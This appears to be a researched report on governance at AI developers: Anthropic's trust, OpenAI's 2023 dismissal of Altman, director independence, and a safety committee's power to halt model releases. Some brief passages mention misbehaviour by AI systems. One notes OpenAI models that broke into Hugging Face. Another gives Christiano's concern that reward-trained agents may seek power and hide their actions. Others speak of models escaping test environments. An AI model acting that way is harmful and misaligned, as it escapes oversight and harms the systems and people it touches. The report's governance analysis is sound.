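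Anthropic (2026) did not say who had elected its next director, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined that April, Anthropic said that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. The board had seven members, so the trust must have elected Liddell too. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic appoints Novartis Chief Executive Officer to board*, reported the change on April 15.

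| Date | Director | Trust-elected directors on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell | 3 of 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | 4 of 7 |

The trust may have been entitled to a majority much earlier. A comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier version of the certificate. Under that version, the final step in the trust's power would take effect on May 24, 2027, or eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. According to the same comment, Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board had made its determination by then, the trust would have been entitled to a majority by July 2025, about nine months before it had one.

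Taking time to find a good director is reasonable, and Anthropic kept its promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years of 2023. But the delay limits the evidence, because for most of the trust's existence the directors it elected could not have outvoted the others. All four of these directors were still on the board in April 2026, so the trust had not removed any of its own appointees by then.

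All four became known as business executives. Narasimhan's experience is the most obviously relevant, since he oversaw the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Whether any of the four would vote to stop a profitable model is unknown.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

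On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

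The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Over the weekend she and other executives pressed for Altman's return. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees released a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of a job for everyone who wanted one. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

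Under the deal that brought Altman back on November 22, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had caused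 the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

### What the 2023 board lacked

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, because four votes were a majority of the six-member board. Microsoft had no board seat, and no stockholder could overrule a nonprofit's board. No court reversed the decision, and Altman returned because the directors agreed to reinstate him.

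OpenAI's directors had much less leverage. California law voids most noncompete clauses, so employees could join a rival at once, and Microsoft was offering to hire all of them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to much of its technology. Many employees expected to sell shares in a pending deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would have lost that money if the company collapsed.

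The board's only remaining threat was to let OpenAI collapse. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of telling management that this would be "consistent with the mission". In principle it could have been, because the charity's purpose is to benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. But the threat was weak because the same people would have continued the same research at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit had no authority.

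The directors also had evidence that they did not use in public. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that he had prepared for the outside directors. Much of its material came from Murati, but within days she was demanding Altman's return. A board that relies on an executive's documents needs to know beforehand whether that executive will support its decision. Employees had to decide whether to back Altman without knowing the details of the accusation against him.

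Poor preparation was the weakness the directors could most easily have fixed. They could have prepared an explanation for the staff, decided what to tell Microsoft, and found an interim chief executive who supported the decision. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

### Two readings of the failure

Toner gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. According to her, the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. The directors kept their plans secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them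 if he found out. She argued that employees had heard only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him.

On this reading, the board was right to act and lost because the people with money at stake had more power than the charity. That suggests a right to appoint and remove directors gives little control over a company whose staff and main partner can leave together.

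The board's critics blame the directors. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a misapplied belief in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into risks from AI. Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, answered Toner by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal and noting that more than 95% of employees had wanted Altman back. If the critics are right, the nonprofit had enough power, and a more competent board could have kept the company together.

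The finding about safety conflicts with Toner's account less than it seems to, because WilmerHale found no dispute over a particular product, while Toner said directors could no longer trust what they heard about safety. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information have a safety problem if he misleads them, even if no dangerous model is about to be released. But WilmerHale worked for the board that replaced Toner's, and OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

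Both sides can agree that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Giving specific examples might have kept Sutskever and some of the employees on the board's side, and talking to Nadella early might have prevented the job offer. But the employees would still have had their shares and been free to leave. A well-prepared board would probably have got better terms, perhaps including an independent inquiry before any reinstatement, but it's far from clear that it could have kept Altman out.

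*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on LessWrong, concludes that the real distribution of power at an AI company may not match its documents. The post also notes that the trust exists to act against people with very large incentives to resist it.

### How the present structures answer it

OpenAI's Class N stock mostly preserves the kind of legal control the nonprofit already had in 2023 and gives the Foundation no new power over employees or Microsoft. The reported two-thirds rule for dismissing a chief executive, if accurate, would not have prevented Altman's dismissal that year, because all three nonemployee directors voted to remove him and two would have been enough. One advantage of the rule is that the outcome no longer depends on an employee director such as Sutskever, whose colleagues could turn against him. But the board is now larger, so more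 directors must agree and keep agreeing under pressure.

The Foundation's safety committee is a more useful solution because it can halt a release without dismissing anyone. Employees who would leave if a popular chief executive were dismissed may well accept a two-month delay to a model. The directors can then act in a milder conflict without risking the whole company.

The agreements with the states do much less to prevent a board from being replaced the way OpenAI's was in November 2023. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. No similar notice is required when the Foundation's own directors resign under pressure and choose successors whom management prefers. The events of 2023 could therefore happen again without an amendment to OpenAI's certificate of incorporation or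 a transfer of Class N shares.

Anthropic's trust separates the people who choose the directors from the company more clearly than OpenAI's structure does. Trustees hold no equity and do not work for the chief executive, so they have less to lose in a confrontation than OpenAI's staff did. They can also replace directors one at a time, without having to run the company themselves. If Class T directors gave in to pressure from employees, the trustees could elect others, subject to any consent right the nominating committee has, though a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers.

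The trust has no better way to respond to a mass departure than OpenAI's board had. Anthropic's founders had already quit OpenAI together in 2020, and they now have both the staff's loyalty and a 50.1% vote on part of the board. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, but Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and its influence came from computing power and job offers. After a public listing, the share price could fall within minutes of a dismissal, and much of the employees' wealth would be tied to it. To make a removal last, the trustees and their directors would need to have a successor the staff would accept and evidence they could publish before the vote took place.

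## Choosing directors who are independent

The power to appoint directors protects a company's mission only if the directors are willing to disagree with management. Charters and stock exchanges therefore call for "independent" directors, but a director can be independent of one group and closely tied to another.

An employee on the board depends on the chief executive for salary and promotion, as Ilya Sutskever did when he voted against Sam Altman in 2023. A director from an investment fund gains when a profitable model goes on sale early. Yasmin Razavi, an Anthropic director, is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm that invested in the company. Customers want new models soon and at low prices, and suppliers of chips or electricity want the company to keep expanding. Independence from the other board is also a question at OpenAI, because a director who sits on both boards and supervises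 the company for the Foundation reviews decisions that he or she helped to make.

### The tests in the California agreement

Paragraph 15 of the California Attorney General's agreement requires a majority of the for-profit company's board to be independent. Employees and managers can't count toward that majority. Other directors count if the board itself decides ("in the determination of the PBC Board") that they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.

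Nasdaq also leaves much of the decision about whether a director is independent to the company's board, but it first applies some fixed exclusions. One of them covers an executive of any business that trades with the company, if the payments in a year exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. That limit is generous for a very large company. If the company had revenue of $10 billion, a customer could pay it almost $500 million a year and the customer's chief executive would still pass this test.

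Paragraph 15 is arguably stricter than Nasdaq's rule, since it excludes any interest that "could" compromise judgment, while Nasdaq's rule excludes only relationships that "would" interfere with it. But OpenAI has not disclosed what standard its board uses, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to explain it in its first annual report on the mission. A listed company has to name its independent directors and describe the relationships its board considered, so OpenAI would have to disclose part of this if it listed its shares.

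Paragraph 16 requires the company to set up three committees, each made up only of independent directors: audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance. It also requires conflict-of-interest policies. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees existed.

A dual director can pass all these tests, because none of them covers service on the other board. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year of the restructuring, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) serve only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice asked for at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board. The absence of the word "current" from the Delaware version turned out to matter.

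Paragraph 21 requires dual directors to take annual training on the duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the for-profit company helps teach directors when to put the charity first. Training may help directors who confuse the two roles, but it does little for those who understand them and have a business interest in the outcome. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer, who would probably help more than training in a dispute.

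When the agreement was announced, CalMatters asked OpenAI what other safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence. OpenAI did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

### Who sits on OpenAI's two boards

In June 2026, OpenAI's structure page listed eight Foundation directors and described all but Altman as independent. Seven of the eight also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together.

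The Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince as dual directors in July and Paul Christiano as a nonprofit-only director in September. This brings the total to 11 directors, which matches the count in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. The table combines these announcements with the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain listed shortly before Christiano joined.

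| Foundation director | Main background | Role on the company's board | Commercial tie listed by critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs Sierra, an AI start-up | Director | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Director | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Director | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
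| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist, former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founded Global Infrastructure Partners | Director | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Director | None |
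| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Director | BNY is a customer |
| Zico Kolter | Machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Non-voting observer | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Non-voting observer | Joined after the list |

Whether OpenAI complies with paragraph 15 depends on which of these ties disqualify a director. If only employment does, eight of the company's nine directors are independent. If every tie in the table does, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman are independent, and the board is two short of the five it needs. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" for this reason.

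Some of these ties are stronger than others. Sierra's product depends on OpenAI's models, so Taylor has an obvious interest in their price and release dates. BNY is a large financial company that could buy AI from someone else, so Vince has much less to gain from a release two months earlier. If ties disqualify only Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi, the company has five independent directors, including Vélez and Vince.

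### The July appointments

The OpenAI Foundation presented Vélez and Vince as leaders who had taken large institutions through technological change. Vélez founded Nubank in 2013 and built it into a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince has run BNY since 2022, after 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included chief risk officer. That job is the closest experience to safety oversight in either man's published biography, but managing a bank's risks is quite different from judging whether a model could escape its test environment.

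The two men were appointed on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Both joined both boards, so the share of Foundation directors who served only the nonprofit fell from one in eight to one in ten. The appointments may still have been good for the business, and both men also have experience with philanthropy, but adding them did nothing to separate the boards.

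### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and its SSC, and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

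In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he took the job. He thinks AI systems may soon automate AI research, which could cause very rapid progress. He also worries that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but warned that these numbers are subjective and do not come from a precise model.

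He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He also wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify.

A director who publishes such views will probably find it easier to object to a release. Some people might doubt his independence because he used to work at OpenAI, but he left five years before he joined the board, and his experience there means he can question the safety staff in technical detail.

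Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models. In that job, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals protect the government's work from conflicts of interest created by his new role at OpenAI, but they do not prevent him from voting on OpenAI's models as a Foundation director.

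The California agreement guarantees the SSC's chair, Kolter, the right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and to receive the information that its directors regularly share. It doesn't give these rights to a second nonprofit-only director, such as Christiano, so OpenAI can change which meetings he may attend and what he may read.

The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the agreement's requirement for a second nonprofit-only director, but concludes that OpenAI did the "bare minimum". The appointment clearly met Delaware's version of the requirement. Whether it met California's is less clear, because that version uses the word "current". If "current" means a director at the time of the agreement in October 2025, one of the seven original dual directors should have given up a seat on the company's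 board. OpenAI's structure page supports this reading, because OpenAI promised there that a second Foundation director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board". If "current" means a director when the year ended, Christiano qualifies. Either reading is possible, but adding a new director left all seven original dual directors on both boards.

### How many votes the nonprofit-only directors have

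Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of directors must attend a meeting for its votes to be valid, and a majority of those present can pass a motion. A corporation's charter or bylaws can require more. If the default rules apply and all 11 Foundation directors attend, a motion needs six votes to pass. Kolter and Christiano have two, so they need four of the nine dual directors to vote with them.

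Nonprofit-only directors would need six votes to pass a motion on their own at a full meeting of the Foundation's 11-member board. They would have six if four of the nine dual directors gave up their seats on the company's board. If all nine kept both seats, the Foundation would need to appoint eight more nonprofit-only directors, for a board of 19. The two current nonprofit-only directors, Kolter and Christiano, can't act alone even when all the others are absent, because six directors must attend.

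Two votes can still decide a close case. Suppose the company's nine directors vote five to four to release a model, and the Foundation's board considers overruling them, perhaps by replacing some of them. If nobody changes sides and Kolter and Christiano join the four dissenters, they have six of the 11 votes, and the Foundation can act. Before Christiano joined the board, the same split would have produced a five-to-five tie, and the motion would have failed. If the company's directors vote six to three, however, the majority also wins on the Foundation's board, six to five.

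It would have made more difference if one of the original dual directors had also given up a seat on the company's board. The company would then have eight directors, and the Foundation would have three who serve only on its board. Three dissenters on the company's board could vote with those three to overrule a five-to-three majority of the company's directors.

Dismissing the chief executive reportedly requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. If that report is accurate and the rule is still in force, six of the eight current nonemployee directors must vote for dismissal, and directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board have no vote.

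Their position on the SSC is much stronger. OpenAI formed the committee in 2024 with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as members, then added Nakasone. Kolter joined that August and became chair in September, when Altman left the committee (OpenAI, 2024). Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an article written with help from AI, lists Kolter, D'Angelo and Nakasone as members. Seligman's profile in the same article does not mention the committee, so it is unclear whether she is still a member.

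With Christiano, the committee therefore appears to have four or five members. Either way, a motion needs three votes, so Kolter and Christiano, the nonprofit-only members, need one ally to pass it. If there are four members, the two of them can also block any motion by forcing a tie. Adding a third nonprofit-only member to a committee of four would give them a majority, with three of five votes. On a committee of five, it would give them only three of six, so the new member would have to replace a dual director. The Foundation's board would have to appoint that person, and dual directors have nine of its 11 votes.

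A director who sits only on the nonprofit's board is also not fully detached from the company's finances. At the restructuring, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it also held a warrant that would bring it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. A delay that lowers OpenAI's value therefore leaves the Foundation with less to give in grants. Kolter and Christiano do not personally profit from the Foundation's holdings, but a director who sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker could easily come to think like a large investor.

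### Business ties in the *Musk v. Altman* record

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made documents about directors' outside investments public. The *OpenAI Report Card* uses them to allege a pattern of "self-dealing", meaning the use of a position of trust to benefit oneself.

The report card's largest example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California agreement. Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, all held personal stakes in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion-energy company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. The report card puts his total holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Its third example is Taylor's company, Sierra, which is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

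The stakes are a serious concern, but they do not by themselves prove self-dealing. A company can legitimately buy from a business in which a director has invested if it has good commercial reasons and the director discloses the interest and takes no part in the decision. Judging the Cerebras contract would require knowing who negotiated it, whether Altman and D'Angelo withdrew from the decision, and how the price compared with other offers. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't check whether it followed its own rules. A congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings.

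These ties probably matter most for safety when a board considers a long slowdown. Delaying one release by two months would have little effect on a signed chip contract. Halting large training runs would reduce the need for chips and electricity, which would put Altman's money at risk even though Inside Philanthropy reports that he owns no equity in OpenAI. D'Angelo's stake may deserve more attention than Altman's, because D'Angelo sits on the committee that can halt a release. Withdrawing from votes on the Cerebras contract would not solve that problem, since nearly every major safety decision affects how much computing power OpenAI needs.

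### Financially disinterested trustees at Anthropic

Anthropic tries to secure independence among the people who choose directors, the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes these trustees as "financially disinterested", but does not describe the directors they elect that way. A trustee with no shares can therefore elect a director who has many, but can also replace that director later without losing money.

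This is stronger protection from investors than OpenAI's directors have, but it covers only a trustee's present interests. Trustees can still take jobs at the company later, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did when he moved from the trust to a senior position at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. A required waiting period between the two roles would make it easier to trust later trustees who are friendly with management.

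Anthropic's board is closer to management. Its chair is Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and her brother Dario is the chief executive. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. Companies commonly create that role when the chair is an executive, so that someone else can lead the outside directors when they meet without management. OpenAI's chair, Taylor, comes from outside the company, but his own company depends on OpenAI's models.

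Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control the nomination of new directors. It exempts "controlled companies", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The independent trust's power over Anthropic's board puts the company in this category. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. The rule would otherwise have kept her off it.

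The exemption exists because a controlling owner can usually protect its own interests. That reasoning applies to the LTBT only if the trust controls its seats, and the nominating committee reportedly has a right of consent over one of them. If so, an executive on that committee will have a say in choosing one of the directors who are supposed to supervise her. OpenAI's agreement with California keeps Altman off the company's nominating committee, because paragraph 16 admits only independent directors. However, he votes on the Foundation's board, which appoints every director of the company.

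Independent overseers may lack expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can be free of financial interests and still depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI now has two nonprofit-only directors who can judge the technical evidence themselves, but they have only two of the 11 votes.

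### Research on foundation-owned companies

Denmark is the best comparison because foundations there have long controlled large businesses, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. They measured the separation between each foundation's leadership and its company's, which they called managerial distance. Companies with greater managerial distance tended to perform better economically.

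Their explanation is that a foundation board at some distance from the company sees it roughly as an outside owner would, and judges it by its results instead of getting involved in running it. The study can't establish that separate boards caused the better performance, since successful companies may be more willing to separate them. Even so, it weakens OpenAI's argument that almost all directors should sit on both boards to avoid fragmented governance, because many Danish companies have done well without so much overlap.

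The finding is much less informative about safety. Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance, and they argue that distance helps because it focuses the foundation's directors on profitability. A separate OpenAI Foundation board might likewise judge OpenAI's profits more strictly, particularly because so much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI stock. Danish foundation directors can also use accounts to compare profits from year to year. Kolter and Christiano have no comparable figure for a model's risk, so distance from the company could leave them with less of the information they need.

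## Giving a board committee power to stop a model

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI directors who sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, need only one more vote to pass a motion on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can act against a single model, whereas the full nonprofit board's main power is to replace the company's directors.

### The committee's powers

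Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's agreement keeps the SSC as a committee of the Foundation. The committee's first job is to oversee and review how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. Because that role alone would only let the committee ask questions and give advice, the paragraph also requires the company and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

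The contract is needed because the SSC is outside the company's chain of command. Without it, a Foundation that objected to a release would have to persuade or replace the company's directors. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law has expressly allowed a corporation to promise a stockholder, such as the Foundation, that it will not take certain actions without someone's approval.

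Paragraph 11 also lets the committee order steps to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release", even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability that a company defines in advance, and crossing it triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI writes its own thresholds and runs most of the tests, so a committee bound by them could be no stricter than management. Delaware obtained the same power for the committee, which the Delaware Department of Justice calls "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

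The power to approve a release differs from the power to halt one when the committee is divided. Suppose a four-member committee splits two against two over releasing a model. Neither side has a majority, so the company can't release the model if it needs the committee's approval, but it can if the committee only has the power to order a halt. Kolter and Christiano could therefore block a release on their own only if the committee's approval were required.

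The agreement does not make clear whether an "effective" approval right means that the company must wait for the committee's approval, or only that it must give the committee time to object. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders know little about that practice. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, would oversee launches and could delay one until safety concerns were addressed. That sounds more like a power to intervene than a requirement that the committee approve each launch.

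The answer is probably in two unpublished documents. The first is the Foundation board's written consent of September 15, 2024, which gives the committee its authority. The California agreement quotes only one phrase from it. The second is the contract with the company. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has disclosed nothing about this contract, not even whether it is still in force. California should have a copy, because paragraph 9 entitles the attorney general to the contract and any material amendment. The Foundation must also notify the state before making material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's approval.

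### The steps before a release

OpenAI's employees test a model, classify it and decide what safeguards it needs before it reaches the SSC. They do this under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The April 2025 version was still in force when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026.

The framework covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber operations, and AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, determines which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the SSC oversees the result.

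GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is the most important case so far because OpenAI designated it as having Critical cyber capabilities. According to AFP, OpenAI warned of this possibility in August 2026, confirmed the designation on September 1, and began a limited rollout two days later. In the table, "documented" means a published framework, agreement or event establishes the point, "claimed" means OpenAI's statement is the only evidence for it, and "unknown" means no public account of it has emerged.

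| Step | What is supposed to happen | What happened with Astra | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests | Staff measure dangerous capabilities | OpenAI judged the cyber capabilities Critical | Designation documented; test results claimed |
| Safety Advisory Group | The group judges thresholds and safeguards | Its advice and any dissent have not emerged | Role documented; advice unknown |
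| Safeguards | OpenAI sets standards, then meets them | OpenAI listed isolated testing, restricted network access, encryption and more monitoring | Claimed |
| Management | Executives accept or reject the group's advice | OpenAI released the model with limits on access | Release documented; who decided, and on what advice, unknown |
| SSC | The committee can withhold approval, require mitigations or halt the release | No vote, condition or request has emerged | Power documented; use unknown |

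OpenAI's claim that Astra reached Critical is fairly credible, since the designation brought extra costs and unwelcome attention. Its claim that the safeguards were sufficient deserves more caution, because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to believe they are.

OpenAI also departed from the order of events in its framework. It had intended to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which is why the 2025 version contains no safeguards or security controls for such a model. The framework also calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches that level. In August OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing and promised an update. It then restarted its largest training run on August 28 and made the Critical designation four days later, still without having updated the framework.

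OpenAI would argue that it had new protections in place by then, and that their effectiveness matters more than which document contains them. Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI was improvising. The protections may well have been good, but OpenAI had not written down beforehand what a Critical model would need, so neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the SSC had a fixed standard to hold management to. The directors would have had to rely on their own judgment, and Kolter was then the only nonprofit-only member, because Christiano was appointed after the rollout had begun.

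The framework was out of date in other ways too. OpenAI had committed to review it at least once a year, but 17 months later it still did not reflect the split between the Foundation and the company, or the SSC's authority under the state agreements to stop a deployment. The agreements apply whether or not OpenAI updates the framework, but employees who consult it during a launch would find an incomplete account of who can overrule them.

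### A second, weaker framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI models. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, but the newer document has no such rule. It also leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for thresholds and safeguards. The older framework commits OpenAI to work with third parties on testing, while under the newer one the company "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the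 newer one mostly covers models it deploys to others.

OpenAI may still follow the stricter rules despite these differences. It kept the Preparedness Framework in effect, and companies rarely promise a regulator more than the law requires. But if OpenAI broke a rule that appears only in that framework, it might not face a penalty under SB 53. The SSC could still insist on the rule, because paragraph 11 lets it require mitigations regardless of what OpenAI's frameworks permit, so the committee may be the strongest check available on these commitments.

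The committee could also use the two documents as an early warning. If management proposed to follow only the Frontier Governance Framework for a particular model, the directors could ask which protections it wanted to drop and why. Management and its critics already disagree about how to apply the rules. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, and OpenAI disputed this. It is unknown whether the SSC considered the question before the release.

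### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He added that there had been no pushback when the committee exercised its authority.

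This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and it establishes that the committee has affected releases. The delays caused by requests for information may be more telling than the formal ones. If a release had to wait while the directors read more data, OpenAI was treating their final review as a requirement for launch. That suggests the approval right was binding in practice, whatever the contract provides.

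However, Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, and his answer leaves out most of what readers would need to judge the committee's strength. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or what they cost. In the earlier example of a model that earns $500 million in profit a month, a three-day delay would cost about $50 million and a two-month delay would cost $1 billion. Management might accept the shorter delay but fight the longer one. It also matters whether OpenAI fixed a problem during each delay or only finished its paperwork.

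The lack of pushback may mean that managers accept that the committee has the last word, which is what the states wanted, or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused managers little trouble. Details of one disagreement in which the company had a lot to lose would be more informative than further assurances that relations are good.

Kolter also described requests, and his phrase "sort of formally" does not suggest a settled procedure for giving management a binding order. Nothing public shows that the SSC has ever refused a release outright. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "compliant" with paragraph 11 based on his testimony. That rating is fair if compliance means that the committee has the power and has used some of it. Not For Private Gain is more cautious about the contractual approval right in paragraph 9, where it presumes compliance.

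His evidence fits poorly with what Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the same trial. Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to describe its legal role. But the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and the committee's chair later testified that it had delayed the company's models. If the company's managers think of the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, they may take its safety committee less seriously in a crisis.

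The May 2026 testimony also predates OpenAI's hardest decisions of the year, which were to disclose the Hugging Face incident, designate a model as Critical and pause its largest training run.

### Who decided the 2026 pauses

In the following months, OpenAI made at least three safety decisions that disrupted its training or release plans. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In late September it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Then, on September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, to the public as planned.

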